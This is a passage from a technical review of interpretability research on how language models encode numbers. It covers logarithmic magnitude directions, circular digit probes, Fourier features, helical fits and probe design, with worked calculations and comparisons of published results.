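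### What the 26 numbers leave open

Cacioli's distances rule out evenly spaced values fairly convincingly, at least as a description of the largest differences between hidden states. They are much weaker evidence on whether the scale is logarithmic or only an ordering, because over the 26 numbers the logarithm correlates at 0.99 with rank, compared with 0.76 with value. Cacioli didn't fit a formula based on rank, and acknowledges that the method can't separate a logarithm from other smooth compressions. The conclusion is therefore about the distances, "not that the model encodes magnitude as a scalar logarithm".

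The set is also poorly suited to a search for digit structure. The only number above 10 that is not a multiple of 10 is 15. If a model placed the units digit on a circle, so that the position repeated every 10, the sixteen multiples of 10 would all occupy the same point. The circle would then contribute nothing to the 120 distances between them, whatever its size. The units digit varies almost only among 1 to 9, where it is identical to the number itself. Apart from 15 and 150, every number in the set is a single nonzero digit, alone or followed by zeros, so the set has no numbers like 57 or 573.

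The split between log-magnitude and digit count doesn't fill this gap. Cacioli presents it as an answer to Levy and Geva's digit circles, but those circles concern which digits a number has, while digit count is only how many it has. For example, 20 and 70 have the same digit count but different positions on the circle for tens.

Cacioli planned to analyze periodic patterns in what the formulas left unexplained, but only if the best formula had an R² below 0.20 in most of the main layers for at least one combination of model and type of quantity. The lowest R² was 0.68, so the analysis never ran. Cacioli takes this as no evidence of remaining periodic structure, but a good logarithmic fit can coexist with a great deal of it. Even an R² of 0.88 leaves 12 percent of the variance in the distances unexplained, and periodic components that barely affect distances between round numbers could still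 identify exact integers.

Sinusoidal probes work well on embeddings, which suggests that embeddings distinguish between neighbouring numbers. Štefánik and colleagues also fitted such probes to every layer of six models as they processed numbers in ordinary text, and the probes were more than 90 percent accurate in most cases. The logarithm can therefore describe the broad spacing of numbers while periodic features distinguish between neighbours.

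A better test would use runs of consecutive integers at several sizes, such as 50 to 59 and 570 to 579. Within the second run, the last digit takes all ten values while the logarithm hardly changes. Numbers such as 499, 500 and 509 would also help separate size from spelling, because 500 is closer in value to 499 but shares more digits with 509. This matters because *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* reports that models' similarity judgments blend numerical closeness with string similarity.

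### Number lines in ordinary text

Results from fixed templates may not carry over to ordinary prose. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) labelled numbers in web text by order of magnitude, from 0 for numbers below 10 to 8 for hundreds of millions. Linear probes predicted this label on new examples with a best R² of 0.54 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.69 in Qwen3 4B.

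Bassi and Tomar averaged the hidden states for each label and applied PCA. The first component accounted for 40 to 62 percent of the variance between the averages and showed no clear progression from small to large. They needed four or five components to reach 90 percent, whereas the columns of a table lay along one main dimension in the same models. So in web text, a supervised direction can recover rough size even though the largest differences between hidden states don't follow numerical order.

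*Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in embeddings. Linear models reconstructed numbers with an R² of at least 0.95, but principal components explained less than 40 percent of the variance.

The method of selection matters for individual neurons too. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for neurons that respond to number size in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily. When they used a criterion that also allows curves, they found neurons in every model that respond most strongly to a middle range of numbers. Such a neuron can't order numbers by itself, because a number below its peak and one above it can produce the same activity.

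## Circular and helical structure in number representations

A single direction in the hidden state gives a number's approximate size, while other parts of the same state hold its exact digits. Probes that read each digit as a position on a circle recover about nine in ten whole numbers up to 2,000. For two-digit numbers, a helix, which combines several circles with a number line, describes the hidden state well.

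### Digits on circles

Levy and Geva place a decimal digit t at the point

[cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)]

on a circle of radius 1, so each digit is a turn of 36° from the one before. The number 375 needs three such circles:

| Place | Digit | Angle | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 3 | 108° | (−0.31, 0.95) |
| Tens | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Units | 5 | 180° | (−1, 0) |

Both coordinates are needed to identify a digit, because the first is the same for 3 and 7 and the second is the same for 0 and 5. With both, the distance between neighbouring digits is 0.62, including between 9 and 0, and the distance between digits that differ by five is 2.

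A circular probe is a matrix P with two rows, each a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. For each decimal place, Levy and Geva chose the P that minimises

Σ ‖P·hᵢ − circle(tᵢ)‖²

where tᵢ is the digit in that place of the i-th training number. To read a new number, they compute the angle of P·h and take the nearest digit.

They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the integers up to 2,000, each with no surrounding text. They fitted the probes on 1,800 of these integers and tested them on the other 200. On average over layers from the third onward, the probes got every digit right for 91 percent of the test numbers in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral. At Mistral's best layer, they made no errors. Llama encodes 375 as one token and Mistral encodes it as three, so the digit circles don't depend on a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits.

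A flexible enough probe might find circles for any labels, so Levy and Geva wrote the same numbers in other bases and fitted new probes to those digits. Accuracy was mostly below 20 percent. Some of these tests were harder, since a number near 2,000 has 11 digits in base 2 and the probes had to predict every digit correctly. But bases 7 to 14 need at most four digits, like base 10, and the probes still failed. Base 5 did relatively well, perhaps because a number's last decimal digit determines its last digit in base 5.

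They also tried to put the whole value on one circle with 2,000 positions, which gave the right number less than 1 percent of the time. They conclude that this representation is too inaccurate for arithmetic. However, the low score may reflect the spacing of the positions more than the precision of the angle. Digits are 36° apart, so a reading can be off by up to 18° and still give the right digit. On the large circle, neighbours are 0.18° apart and the margin is only 0.09°. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8.3°, the probe would get all three digits right about 91 percent of the time, but would get the right number on the large circle only 0.9 percent of the time. A model can hold a number exactly by splitting it across several circles, even if every angle is imprecise.

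The circles partly carry over to number words. Levy and Geva tested the Llama probes on "zero" to "fifty" without refitting them, and accuracy peaked at 68.6 percent at layer 14. The model may therefore use similar circles for "forty-two" and 42, though the word form also names the two digits separately.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that a Gemma model arranges digits in a circle, which becomes clearer in deeper layers. On three-digit arithmetic problems, probes at those layers recovered the model's answer with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly.

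Levy and Geva present the digit circles as an alternative to a representation of a number's value, but they acknowledge that hidden states may contain several representations of the same number.

### Fourier peaks

Fourier analysis tests many periods at once, whereas a circular probe can only find a period the researcher chose in advance. It treats each entry of the embedding as a curve over the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and splits that curve into waves. A wave with period 10, for example, has the same height at 3, 13 and 23. Adding up each wave's strength across all entries gives a spectrum, in which a strong periodic feature appears as a peak.

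Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, analyzed GPT-2 XL's embeddings of the integers from 0 to 520 in this way. They found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and similar patterns in other pretrained models.

All four periods fit into 10 a whole number of times, so each of these waves depends only on the last digit. If the ten digits formed a perfect circle, the only peak would be at 10. The other peaks mean the digits also differ in ways a circle doesn't capture. The wave with period 2 separates even digits from odd ones, and the waves with period 5 have the same values at 2 and 7.

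Longer periods carry information about size. For the problem 15 + 93, Zhou and colleagues split the model's scores for all possible answers into waves. A wave with period 520 raises the scores of numbers around 108 but is too broad to distinguish 108 from nearby numbers. The short waves raise the scores of numbers with the right parity or last digit. The sum of the five strongest waves is highest at exactly 108.

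The periodic features seem to come from training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on addition alone, starting from random weights, its embeddings did not develop these features. It solved 94.4 percent of the test problems, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The pretrained version solved 99.7 percent after further training on addition. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54 percent from random weights, but 100 percent in all five runs when it started with pretrained embeddings. This shows that pretrained embeddings help a model learn addition, but the periodic features may not be the reason, since the embeddings contain other information too.

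### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, put the circles and the number line into a single formula. They studied the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and modelled the hidden state for a number a as

h(a) ≈ C·B(a)

where B(a) is a list of nine functions:

[a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

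The first function is the number itself, and the other eight are a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C assigns each function a direction in the space of hidden states. With only one period, the points would lie on a helix, circling while moving steadily forward. With four periods, there are four circles that share one forward direction, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the result a generalized helix.

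The angles for three numbers show what each part contributes:

| Component | 57 | 58 | 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 57 | 58 | 67 |
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| Period 5 | 144° | 216° | 144° |
| Period 10 | 252° | 288° | 252° |
| Period 100 | 205.2° | 208.8° | 241.2° |

The short periods clearly separate 57 from 58 but not at all from 67. The line and the period of 100 separate 57 from 67 far better than from 58. One of the nine functions, sin(2πa/2), is zero for every whole number. Period 2 therefore takes up one dimension instead of two, with one position for even numbers and one for odd numbers.

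The circle with period 100 also differs from Levy and Geva's circle for the tens digit, where all the numbers from 70 to 79 belong at 252°. On the helix, the angle increases gradually from 252° for 70 to 284.4° for 79.

To fit the helix at a given layer, Kantamneni and Tegmark first used PCA to reduce the hidden states to 100 dimensions. They found C by linear regression, then converted it back to the full space. The regression predicts the hidden state from the number, which is the reverse of usual probing.

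The helical fit uses the periods 2, 5 and 10 because GPT-J's hidden states after layer 0 had Fourier peaks there. The peak at 2 appeared in an analysis of 360 numbers but not in one of 361. Fourier analysis of N numbers tests only the periods N/k for whole numbers k, and no k gives exactly 2 when N is odd. The fit also includes the period 100, partly because the component with that period was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10, so the fit assumes some of the decimal structure that it describes.

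Several checks suggest that the fit isn't an artefact of using nine functions. In one, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with 100 as its only period to all numbers not ending in 3, then projected the remaining ten onto it. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95, for instance. Their main test was to substitute the fitted state for the real one during a calculation. This substitution worked well for addition, including on numbers left out of the fit, but a fit to shuffled numbers had no effect. On some other tasks the helix did worse than the same number of principal components, so it probably doesn't capture everything the models represent about a number.

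The helix has a strong linear part. In GPT-J, the first principal component of the hidden states for 0 to 99 increases almost linearly with the number. A line fitted to the first 50 components had an R² of 0.997. A linear probe and a circular probe can both succeed on the same hidden state because each uses a different part of it.

The linear and periodic parts overlap a little. Over the numbers from 0 to 99, the sine with period 100 and the number itself correlate at about −0.78, so a regression can't fully separate their contributions. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the directions for these two functions were similar, while the others were mostly at right angles. Some of what looks like a number line could therefore be part of the circle with period 100.

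The line also breaks at 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark extended their analysis of GPT-J to numbers up to 360, the first principal component jumped sharply between two-digit and three-digit numbers. They infer that the model represents the two groups in different spaces, and they limit the helix to numbers below 100. Levy and Geva saw a similar split in an early layer of Llama 3 8B, where numbers from 0 to 99 formed their own half circle at the edge of a larger one. These results don't support the claim that a single helix represents all numbers.

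### Peaks without readable digits

A Fourier peak at period 10 doesn't guarantee that a probe can recover the last digit. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every kind of language model they examined, and also in word embeddings that predate large language models. The same peaks appeared when they replaced each number's embedding with its frequency in the training text, a single value that doesn't come from any model. These peaks probably appear because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than their neighbours.

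To test for more than a peak, Fu and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict n mod 10, the last digit of n, from the embedding. Such a classifier computes one weighted sum for each of the ten digits and picks the highest. They measured success with Cohen's κ, which subtracts the accuracy of random guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/10) / (1 − 1/10)

They report κ as a percentage, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They trained several models of up to about 320 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. A Transformer, the architecture of most current language models, reached a κ of 85, which corresponds to an accuracy of 86.5 percent. Gated DeltaNet, a newer design that keeps a running summary of the text, reached 78. An LSTM, an older design that also keeps a running summary, was at chance, even though its embeddings had more power at period 10 than the Transformer's.

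In the LSTM, the average embeddings for the ten last digits differ, which produces the peak. But numbers with the same last digit differ from each other by much more along the same directions, so the groups overlap. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input as in a Transformer, κ rose to 39 for the last digit and to 85 for whether a number is even or odd.

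They also prove that power at a period isn't enough, using embeddings with only one value per number:

e(n) = A·r + B·m

For period 10, r is the last digit and m is the number of complete tens, so 375 has r = 5 and m = 37. A sets the distance between different last digits, and B spreads out numbers that share a last digit. The total power at period 10 and the shorter periods that divide it depends only on how far apart the ten averages are, with one average for each last digit. Changing B shifts all ten averages equally, so it does not change that power.

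For the numbers from 0 to 999 with A = 5, the power is the same whether B is 0.03 or 31. If B is 0.03, numbers with the same last digit spread over less than 3 units, so the ten digits occupy separate stretches of the line and a linear classifier can identify nearly all of them. If B is 31, the stretches overlap almost completely and the best possible accuracy is about 11 percent.

Rewriting the formula shows how this example relates to a number line:

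e(n) = (B/10)·n + (A − B/10)·r

The first term is a straight number line, and the second is a sawtooth that restarts every ten. At B = 50 the sawtooth disappears and e(n) is 5n. A plain number line therefore has as much power at period 10 as the embedding with readable digits, but it has no peak there because nearby periods are just as strong. At B = 31, the power at period 10 is about 2.6 times that of its neighbours. The proof requires B above 45, where the ratio is at most about 1.2. So the theorem establishes that power at period 10 alone doesn't make digits readable, while the evidence about prominent peaks comes from the LSTM and the word frequencies.

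The theorem also covers the case where there is no power at a period. The averages for all the remainders are then identical, and Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can beat chance. This applies only to probes that rely on those averages. For example, if three even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2, both groups average zero, but a cut at zero still classifies four of the six correctly.

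The warning matters less for large pretrained models, because digits can be read from their embeddings. Fu and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and κ for the last digit was above 99 in all of them. The last digit doesn't help to predict a number's remainder after division by 7, and κ for that remainder was at chance level in every model except DeepSeek-V3, where it was 84. DeepSeek-V3's embeddings therefore contain periodic structure beyond decimal digits.

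A linear classifier needs only ten separable groups, which could be in any order, so even a κ of 100 doesn't establish that the digits lie on a circle. The order does matter for a circular probe, which has only two dimensions.

### Where the structure comes from

Fu and colleagues trained the same small Transformer on altered versions of the text, or with limits on how much of it the model could see at once. The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 survived every change, but the readability of the last digit did not:

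| Change | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 number tokens visible together | 77.2 |
| Only 64 tokens visible together | 72.0 |
| At most 2 number tokens visible together | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number token visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Only 2 tokens visible together | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for those of other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | chance |

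The random draws kept each number's overall frequency and removed everything else, so frequency alone can explain the peaks. To make the digits readable, a model also has to learn which words and other numbers tend to appear near a number. No single source of this information explains the whole effect.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account of how context can produce a circle. Its example is the months of the year, which language models also arrange in a circle. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. The paper proves that this symmetry produces the circle in word-embedding models. The circle persists even without the sentences that mention two months together. Digits may follow a similar pattern, but the proof concerns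 simpler models, and its examples don't include the digits of a number.

Training on arithmetic can also make digits readable from a model's number representations, depending on the tokenizer. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers only on addition, with up to three digits per token. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the spectrum developed sharp peaks, and κ was nearly perfect for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When every number and sum fitted into one token, κ stayed near chance, and the spectrum varied with the training method and the random starting point.

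Their explanation is that a long sum forces the model to do modular arithmetic. If two tokens add up to 1,300, the model has to write 300 and carry 1, so it needs the remainder after division by 1,000. Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 are part of that calculation. A sum that fits into one token requires no carry between tokens. This agrees with the earlier result for GPT-2 XL, which developed no peaks when Zhou and colleagues trained it from scratch on single-token sums.

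Which remainders are readable also depends on the number base. Models that learned addition in base 15 had readable remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and no remainder was readable. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that 16, unlike 10 and 15, isn't a product of two smaller numbers with no common factor.

### An exception

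Štefánik and colleagues call the periodic structure "almost perfectly universal". They found that the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families all had the same 63 strongest Fourier frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest number for which the agreement was perfect, so the exact figure matters little, but the embeddings of other tokens showed no comparable agreement. They left out models with more than 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits.

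That limit excludes the one clear exception so far, OLMo 2 32B. Kadlčík and colleagues found wave-like patterns in the number embeddings of most of the models they tested, but their sinusoidal probe did poorly on this one. The principal components of its embeddings showed little regularity, and the Fourier spectrum lacked the usual few dominant peaks.

Yet OLMo 2 32B got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong, fewer than any of the smaller OLMo 2 models, and 0.37 percent of subtractions. Periodic embeddings are therefore not necessary for accurate addition. The model might still build digit circles in later layers, which Kadlčík and colleagues did not examine.

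## What one direction keeps and discards when digits lie on circles

Magnitude probes and circular probes are both linear, but a magnitude probe computes one weighted sum of the hidden state's entries and a circular probe computes two. One weighted sum can recover a number's approximate size from a hidden state that also contains digit circles, and part of the size from one that contains only circles. It loses the exact digits because neighbouring numbers lie close together on a line but far apart on a digit circle.

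### Linear and one-dimensional

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, write a circular probe for Llama 3.1 8B as a pair of ordinary linear probes:

(w_cos·h + b_cos, w_sin·h + b_sin)

They fit one probe to the cosine of the number's angle and the other to its sine. For a character-counting task, they add a third probe, w_count·h + b_count, for the count itself. Together the three probes form a linear map from 4,096 dimensions to three, and their outputs give a position on a helix. Getting a digit from a circular probe then requires converting the cosine and sine into an angle, which is the only nonlinear step.

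So the circles are a problem only for linear probes with a single output. Projecting a circle onto a line folds it in half. At most angles, no two digits land in exactly the same place, but some end up much closer together. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring digits are 0.62 apart. On the line in the same plane that best separates the digits, the closest are only about 0.13 apart, and the order is 0, 1, 9, 2, 8, 3, 7, 4, 6, 5.

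Is a circle really one two-dimensional feature, or just two one-dimensional features side by side? Engels and colleagues give a formal test. A feature f is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- separable: p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b), so neither part contains information about the other
- mixture: the distribution is a sum of two that don't overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions because b is constant there

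If no rotation and shift can split the feature in this way, it is irreducible. Latitude and longitude, for example, are a separable feature, and a code with one dimension for each dog breed is a mixture. A continuous circle is irreducible. However it is rotated, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are not independent. It isn't a mixture either, because no straight line passes through more than two of its points.

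Ten separate digits are a less clear case, because a line through two of them contains a fifth of the data. For such cases, Engels and colleagues define graded versions of both conditions. One is the least information that the two parts share under any rotation, and the other is the largest fraction of points that fit in a narrow band around a line.

For the numbers from 0 to 99, the definition separates the tens circle from the units circle because every tens digit occurs equally often with every units digit. It doesn't separate a number line from the circles, since an exact position on the line determines both digits. Noise weakens this dependence. A reading that could be off by ten in either direction gives almost no information about the units digit, so in practice researchers can study the line and the units circle as if they were separate.

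### Reading the line past the circles

The helix fitted by Kantamneni and Tegmark, h = C·B(a), shows how both kinds of probe can work on one vector. Written out column by column, with e for everything the formula leaves out, it is

h(a) = a·c + Σ [cos(2πa/T)·u_T + sin(2πa/T)·v_T] + e

The sum runs over the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The vector c is the column of C for the number itself, while u_T and v_T are the columns for the cosine and sine of each period. Now take a direction w at right angles to every u_T and v_T. All the periodic terms vanish from the dot product, which leaves

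w·h = (w·c)·a + w·e

Apart from noise, the reading is proportional to the number, and the circles do not affect it. Subtracting from c its projection onto the span of the periodic columns gives w. This works unless c lies entirely in that span, which covers at most seven of the 4,096 dimensions. Similarly, a circular probe whose two rows are orthogonal to c and to the other circles recovers an angle, and the line does not affect it.

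The reading becomes less precise if c is close to the periodic columns. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction and that c makes an angle θ with the space of the periodic columns. The error in the recovered number then has a standard deviation of

σ / (‖c‖·sin θ)

An angle of 30° doubles the error compared with a right angle. This matters for the fitted helices, in which c is close to the column for the sine with period 100. A probe fitted by regression may also include some of that sine, since doing so can lower the squared error.

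### Size from circles alone

Now suppose there is no line at all. The hidden state for each number from 0 to 99 contains only one circle for the tens digit and one for the units digit. A linear probe for the value still does surprisingly well. Since the two digits vary independently, least squares fits each one separately, and the best fit for a digit t is

4.5 − cos(36°·t) − 3.08·sin(36°·t)

The table shows what this formula gives, and what happens if each digit also has components with periods 5 and 2.

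| True digit | Circle only | With periods 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

With the circle alone, the fit recovers little more than which half of the circle a digit is on, giving low readings to digits below 5 and high readings to the rest. The reading for a two-digit number is ten times the fitted tens digit plus the fitted units digit. Both 57 and 97 get 62.7, because 5 and 9 have the same fitted value. Even so, R² is about 0.63 and the correlation is 0.80.

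Each further component adds a fixed share of the digit's variance. For a component with period 10/k, the share is

0.5 / (8.25·sin²(18°·k))

for k from 1 to 4, and half of that for k = 5. The number 8.25 is the variance of a digit that takes all ten values equally often.

| Period | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.635 |
| 5 | 0.175 |
| 3.33 | 0.093 |
| 2.5 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.030 |

Periods 10, 5 and 2 together give an R² of about 0.84. Adding 2.5, the other period at which Zhou and colleagues found a peak in GPT-2 XL, raises it to 0.91. With all five periods, R² is exactly 1, because the ten digits then occupy nine dimensions and a weighted sum can assign them any ten values. A probe could fit a scrambled order of the digits equally well, so the perfect score would not show that the model arranges digits by size.

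R² also depends very little on the last digit. Over the numbers from 0 to 99, the tens digit accounts for 99 percent of the variance, so a probe that got every tens digit right and always predicted 4.5 for the units would have an R² of 0.99.

Real models seem to have more than circles. GPT-J's first principal component is close to a number line. PCA would not single out such a line from two digit circles of equal radius, because all four of their dimensions would have the same variance. The linear fit to GPT-J's first 50 components is weaker evidence for this. Without the line, the helix's circles, including the one with period 100, would give a fit of only about 0.62, but 50 components could contain many other waves, and enough of them can add up to a line.

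Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that a linear probe can work on a representation with much more structure than the probe uses. They model a hidden state as a sum of pairs, each combining an item with its position, such as the number 7 in third place. They fitted this model to small networks that copy or reverse sequences, and to larger language models reading simple sentences. They then calculated linear probes from the fitted model, without training, and these performed comparably to trained probes. The experiments didn't involve magnitude, but "7 in the tens place" is the same kind of pair, and a weighted sum over such pairs can give a number's value.

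### Probes with more than one direction

If exact digits need several dimensions, probes that use several should recover numbers that a single direction misses. Kadlčík and colleagues tested this on embeddings with four probes. Two of them use one direction a and return a value for the embedding x, which the researchers round to an integer:

- linear: a·x + b
- log-linear: exp(a·x + b) − 1

The other two give every integer i a score, and the highest score wins:

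- binary: (W_out·βᵢ)·(W_in·x)
- sinusoidal: (W_out·sᵢ)·(W_in·x)

Here βᵢ lists the binary digits of i, and sᵢ lists sines and cosines of i at many frequencies. Training leaves these codes fixed and adjusts only the matrices W_in, which reduces the embedding to 100 dimensions, and W_out, which maps the codes into the same 100 dimensions.

Each score is a dot product with W_in·x, so it is again a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. The sinusoidal probe is therefore linear until its last step, when it picks the highest score. Its weighted sums can span up to 100 dimensions, compared with one for the linear probe.

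Kadlčík and colleagues split the integers from 0 to 999 into 20 groups and tested each group with probes trained without it. The probes had to choose among all 1,000 integers, including ones that were never an option in training, which is possible because the fixed sine code supplies a label for every integer. As a control, the researchers ran the probes on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings. Accuracy was zero on both, so the sine code can't produce correct answers without a matching pattern in the embeddings.

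The sinusoidal probe outperformed the binary probe and the two regressions. In Llama 3 1B it misclassified only four integers (0, 4, 977 and 999), an accuracy of 99.6 percent. The binary probe also scores integers instead of rounding a value, and it did worse, so scoring alone is less likely to explain the sinusoidal probe's advantage. The control is imperfect because the sine code is longer than the ten binary digits needed for numbers up to 999.

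The regressions may also have overfitted, since Kadlčík and colleagues used least squares and mention no penalty on large weights. An embedding in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so a regression on about 950 integers can fit all of them exactly and still do badly on the rest. A penalised probe might do better, but it would need an R² of about 0.999999 to match the sinusoidal probe.

Štefánik and colleagues extended the comparison to hidden states, using numbers in ordinary text. They also built a stricter sinusoidal probe, in which each latent feature j gets exactly one wave. The score for an integer r is

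Σ Aⱼ·sin(φⱼ + fⱼ·r)·(W_in·x)ⱼ

and training sets the amplitude Aⱼ, the phase φⱼ and the frequency fⱼ of every wave. Their roughly 700,000 passages came from eight datasets and covered times, arithmetic, medicine and cooking. The integers in the test set did not occur in training.

Both sinusoidal probes outperformed the older types, and their average accuracy over the models fell below 80 percent in only two cases. For the stricter probe, most of the low scores in individual models came from the first and last layers. The researchers found that these layers spread information about a number over most of their features, while the middle layers concentrate it in a small set.

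This information also lies in much the same directions across the middle layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe fitted to one layer worked well on most others, apart from the first and the last. In all six models, a probe fitted to every layer except one was close to 100 percent accurate on the held-out layer when that layer was an intermediate one. Zhu and colleagues fitted a separate magnitude direction at each layer, so their results could not show whether the direction stays the same across layers.

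The choice of probe can affect how much of a long number seems to be present in a hidden state. Štefánik and colleagues took numbers that span two to six tokens and tried to recover every token from the hidden state at the last one. In Llama 3.2 1B, the sinusoidal probe recovered the token just before the last with 99 percent accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, and it was close to zero for the fifth token back. They compared this probe with TunedLens, a general tool that uses a linear map for each layer to translate a hidden state into the model's eventual prediction. TunedLens recovered earlier number tokens only up to two places back, with at most 50 percent accuracy, so someone using it alone would have concluded that most of the number was missing.

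### Why a nonlinear probe gained nothing

Zhu and colleagues compared their linear probe with a small neural network that had 256 hidden units. The network could have learned to convert digit circles into an exact value, but it did no better than the probe on any of their measures.

They trained both probes to minimise the squared error on log₂ x, and on that scale the later digits hardly matter. The base-2 logarithms of 123,456 and 123,457 differ by about 0.00001. The table shows the average squared error of the best estimate of log₂ x from only the leading digits of a number like 123,456.

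| Leading digits known | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 1, 2 | 0.001 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.00001 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.0000001 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.000000001 |

If errors are normally distributed and half the readings are within 1 percent, the mean squared error is about 0.00045. The probes did slightly worse than that. Learning the last digit of a six-digit number would therefore reduce the error by less than one part in 400,000, which is too small to distinguish from random variation between examples during training.

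This explains why the network didn't learn the last digits, but not why it failed to improve on the third, which would have cut the error by a factor of about 40. A likely reason is that the network had only 7,200 training problems for about a million weights. It would have had to learn how to interpret each digit circle, and then to combine the digits differently for each length from 2 to 10.

Levy and Geva's separate digit probes avoided both difficulties because their training counted an error in the units digit as much as an error in the thousands digit. The network's failure therefore shows only that, under its training method, a single direction estimates size about as well as a small network. The hidden state may still contain more precise information.

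### Why a curve separates neighbours better than a line

A simple calculation suggests why a model would store exact digits on circles instead of on one long line. Suppose that each dimension can hold values from −1 to 1 and that every reading has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the numbers from 0 to 99 lie along one dimension, neighbours are 0.02 apart, and rounding gives the right number about 8 percent of the time. Two circles of radius 1, one for each digit, take up four dimensions and give both digits correctly about 99.6 percent of the time.

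The circles are more precise mainly because a circle reuses the same space for every ten numbers, though a second circle or a number line is then needed to tell the tens apart. The circles also use more dimensions, but this explains less of the difference. A line running diagonally through the same four dimensions would be twice as long and would still give the right number only 16 percent of the time.

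*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) makes a similar argument about character counts. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters it has used since the last line break, although its input consists of tokens rather than characters.

A linear probe for this count had an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. Gurnee and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the model represents the count along a single line. They averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six components captured 95 percent of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components.

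They give two reasons for the curve, the first of which is resolution. To fit 150 distinguishable positions on a line, the model would need either a very long range or very small gaps between positions. But models rescale hidden states between steps, which limits how far apart points on a line can be. A curve can keep all positions at a similar distance from the origin and still separate neighbours. Giving each count its own dimension could make every pair equally distinct, but would take 150 dimensions. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions is a compromise. Nearby counts have similar vectors, counts further apart have opposed ones, and counts further apart still have slightly similar ones again.

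The other reason is that a curve allows computations that a line does not. To decide whether a line is nearly full, an attention head compares the current count i with the line width k by means of a dot product. If both were positions on a line, the dot product would be proportional to i·k, which keeps growing with i and has no peak near the end of the line. On a circle with period T, the dot product is

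cos(2π(i − k)/T)

This depends only on the difference between the two and is highest when they are equal. The head can rotate one of the circles to move the peak to a point just before the line is full.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this with the curves. They fitted a separate probe for each count and each width, then measured the cosine similarity between the count and width probes, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Before a head's transformation, similarity peaked at about 0.25, where the count equaled the width. Afterwards it peaked close to 1, where the count was slightly below the width. Several heads peak at different distances from the end of the line, and together they give a finer estimate of the space left than any one head could.

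Interventions confirmed that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. Removing it had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average state for one count with the average state for another changed whether the model broke the line.

The evidence for better resolution is weaker than the evidence for the computation. If the counts are evenly spread from 1 to 150, one direction's R² of 0.985 corresponds to a typical error of about 5.3 characters. The researchers also trained 150 classifiers, one for each count, which can use all the dimensions of the curve. These had a typical error of 5, so one direction seems to give the count almost as precisely as all the classifiers together. As with the digit circles, a weighted sum can combine several curved components into a nearly straight line. Noise in the model's own count may also limit how precise any probe can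 be.

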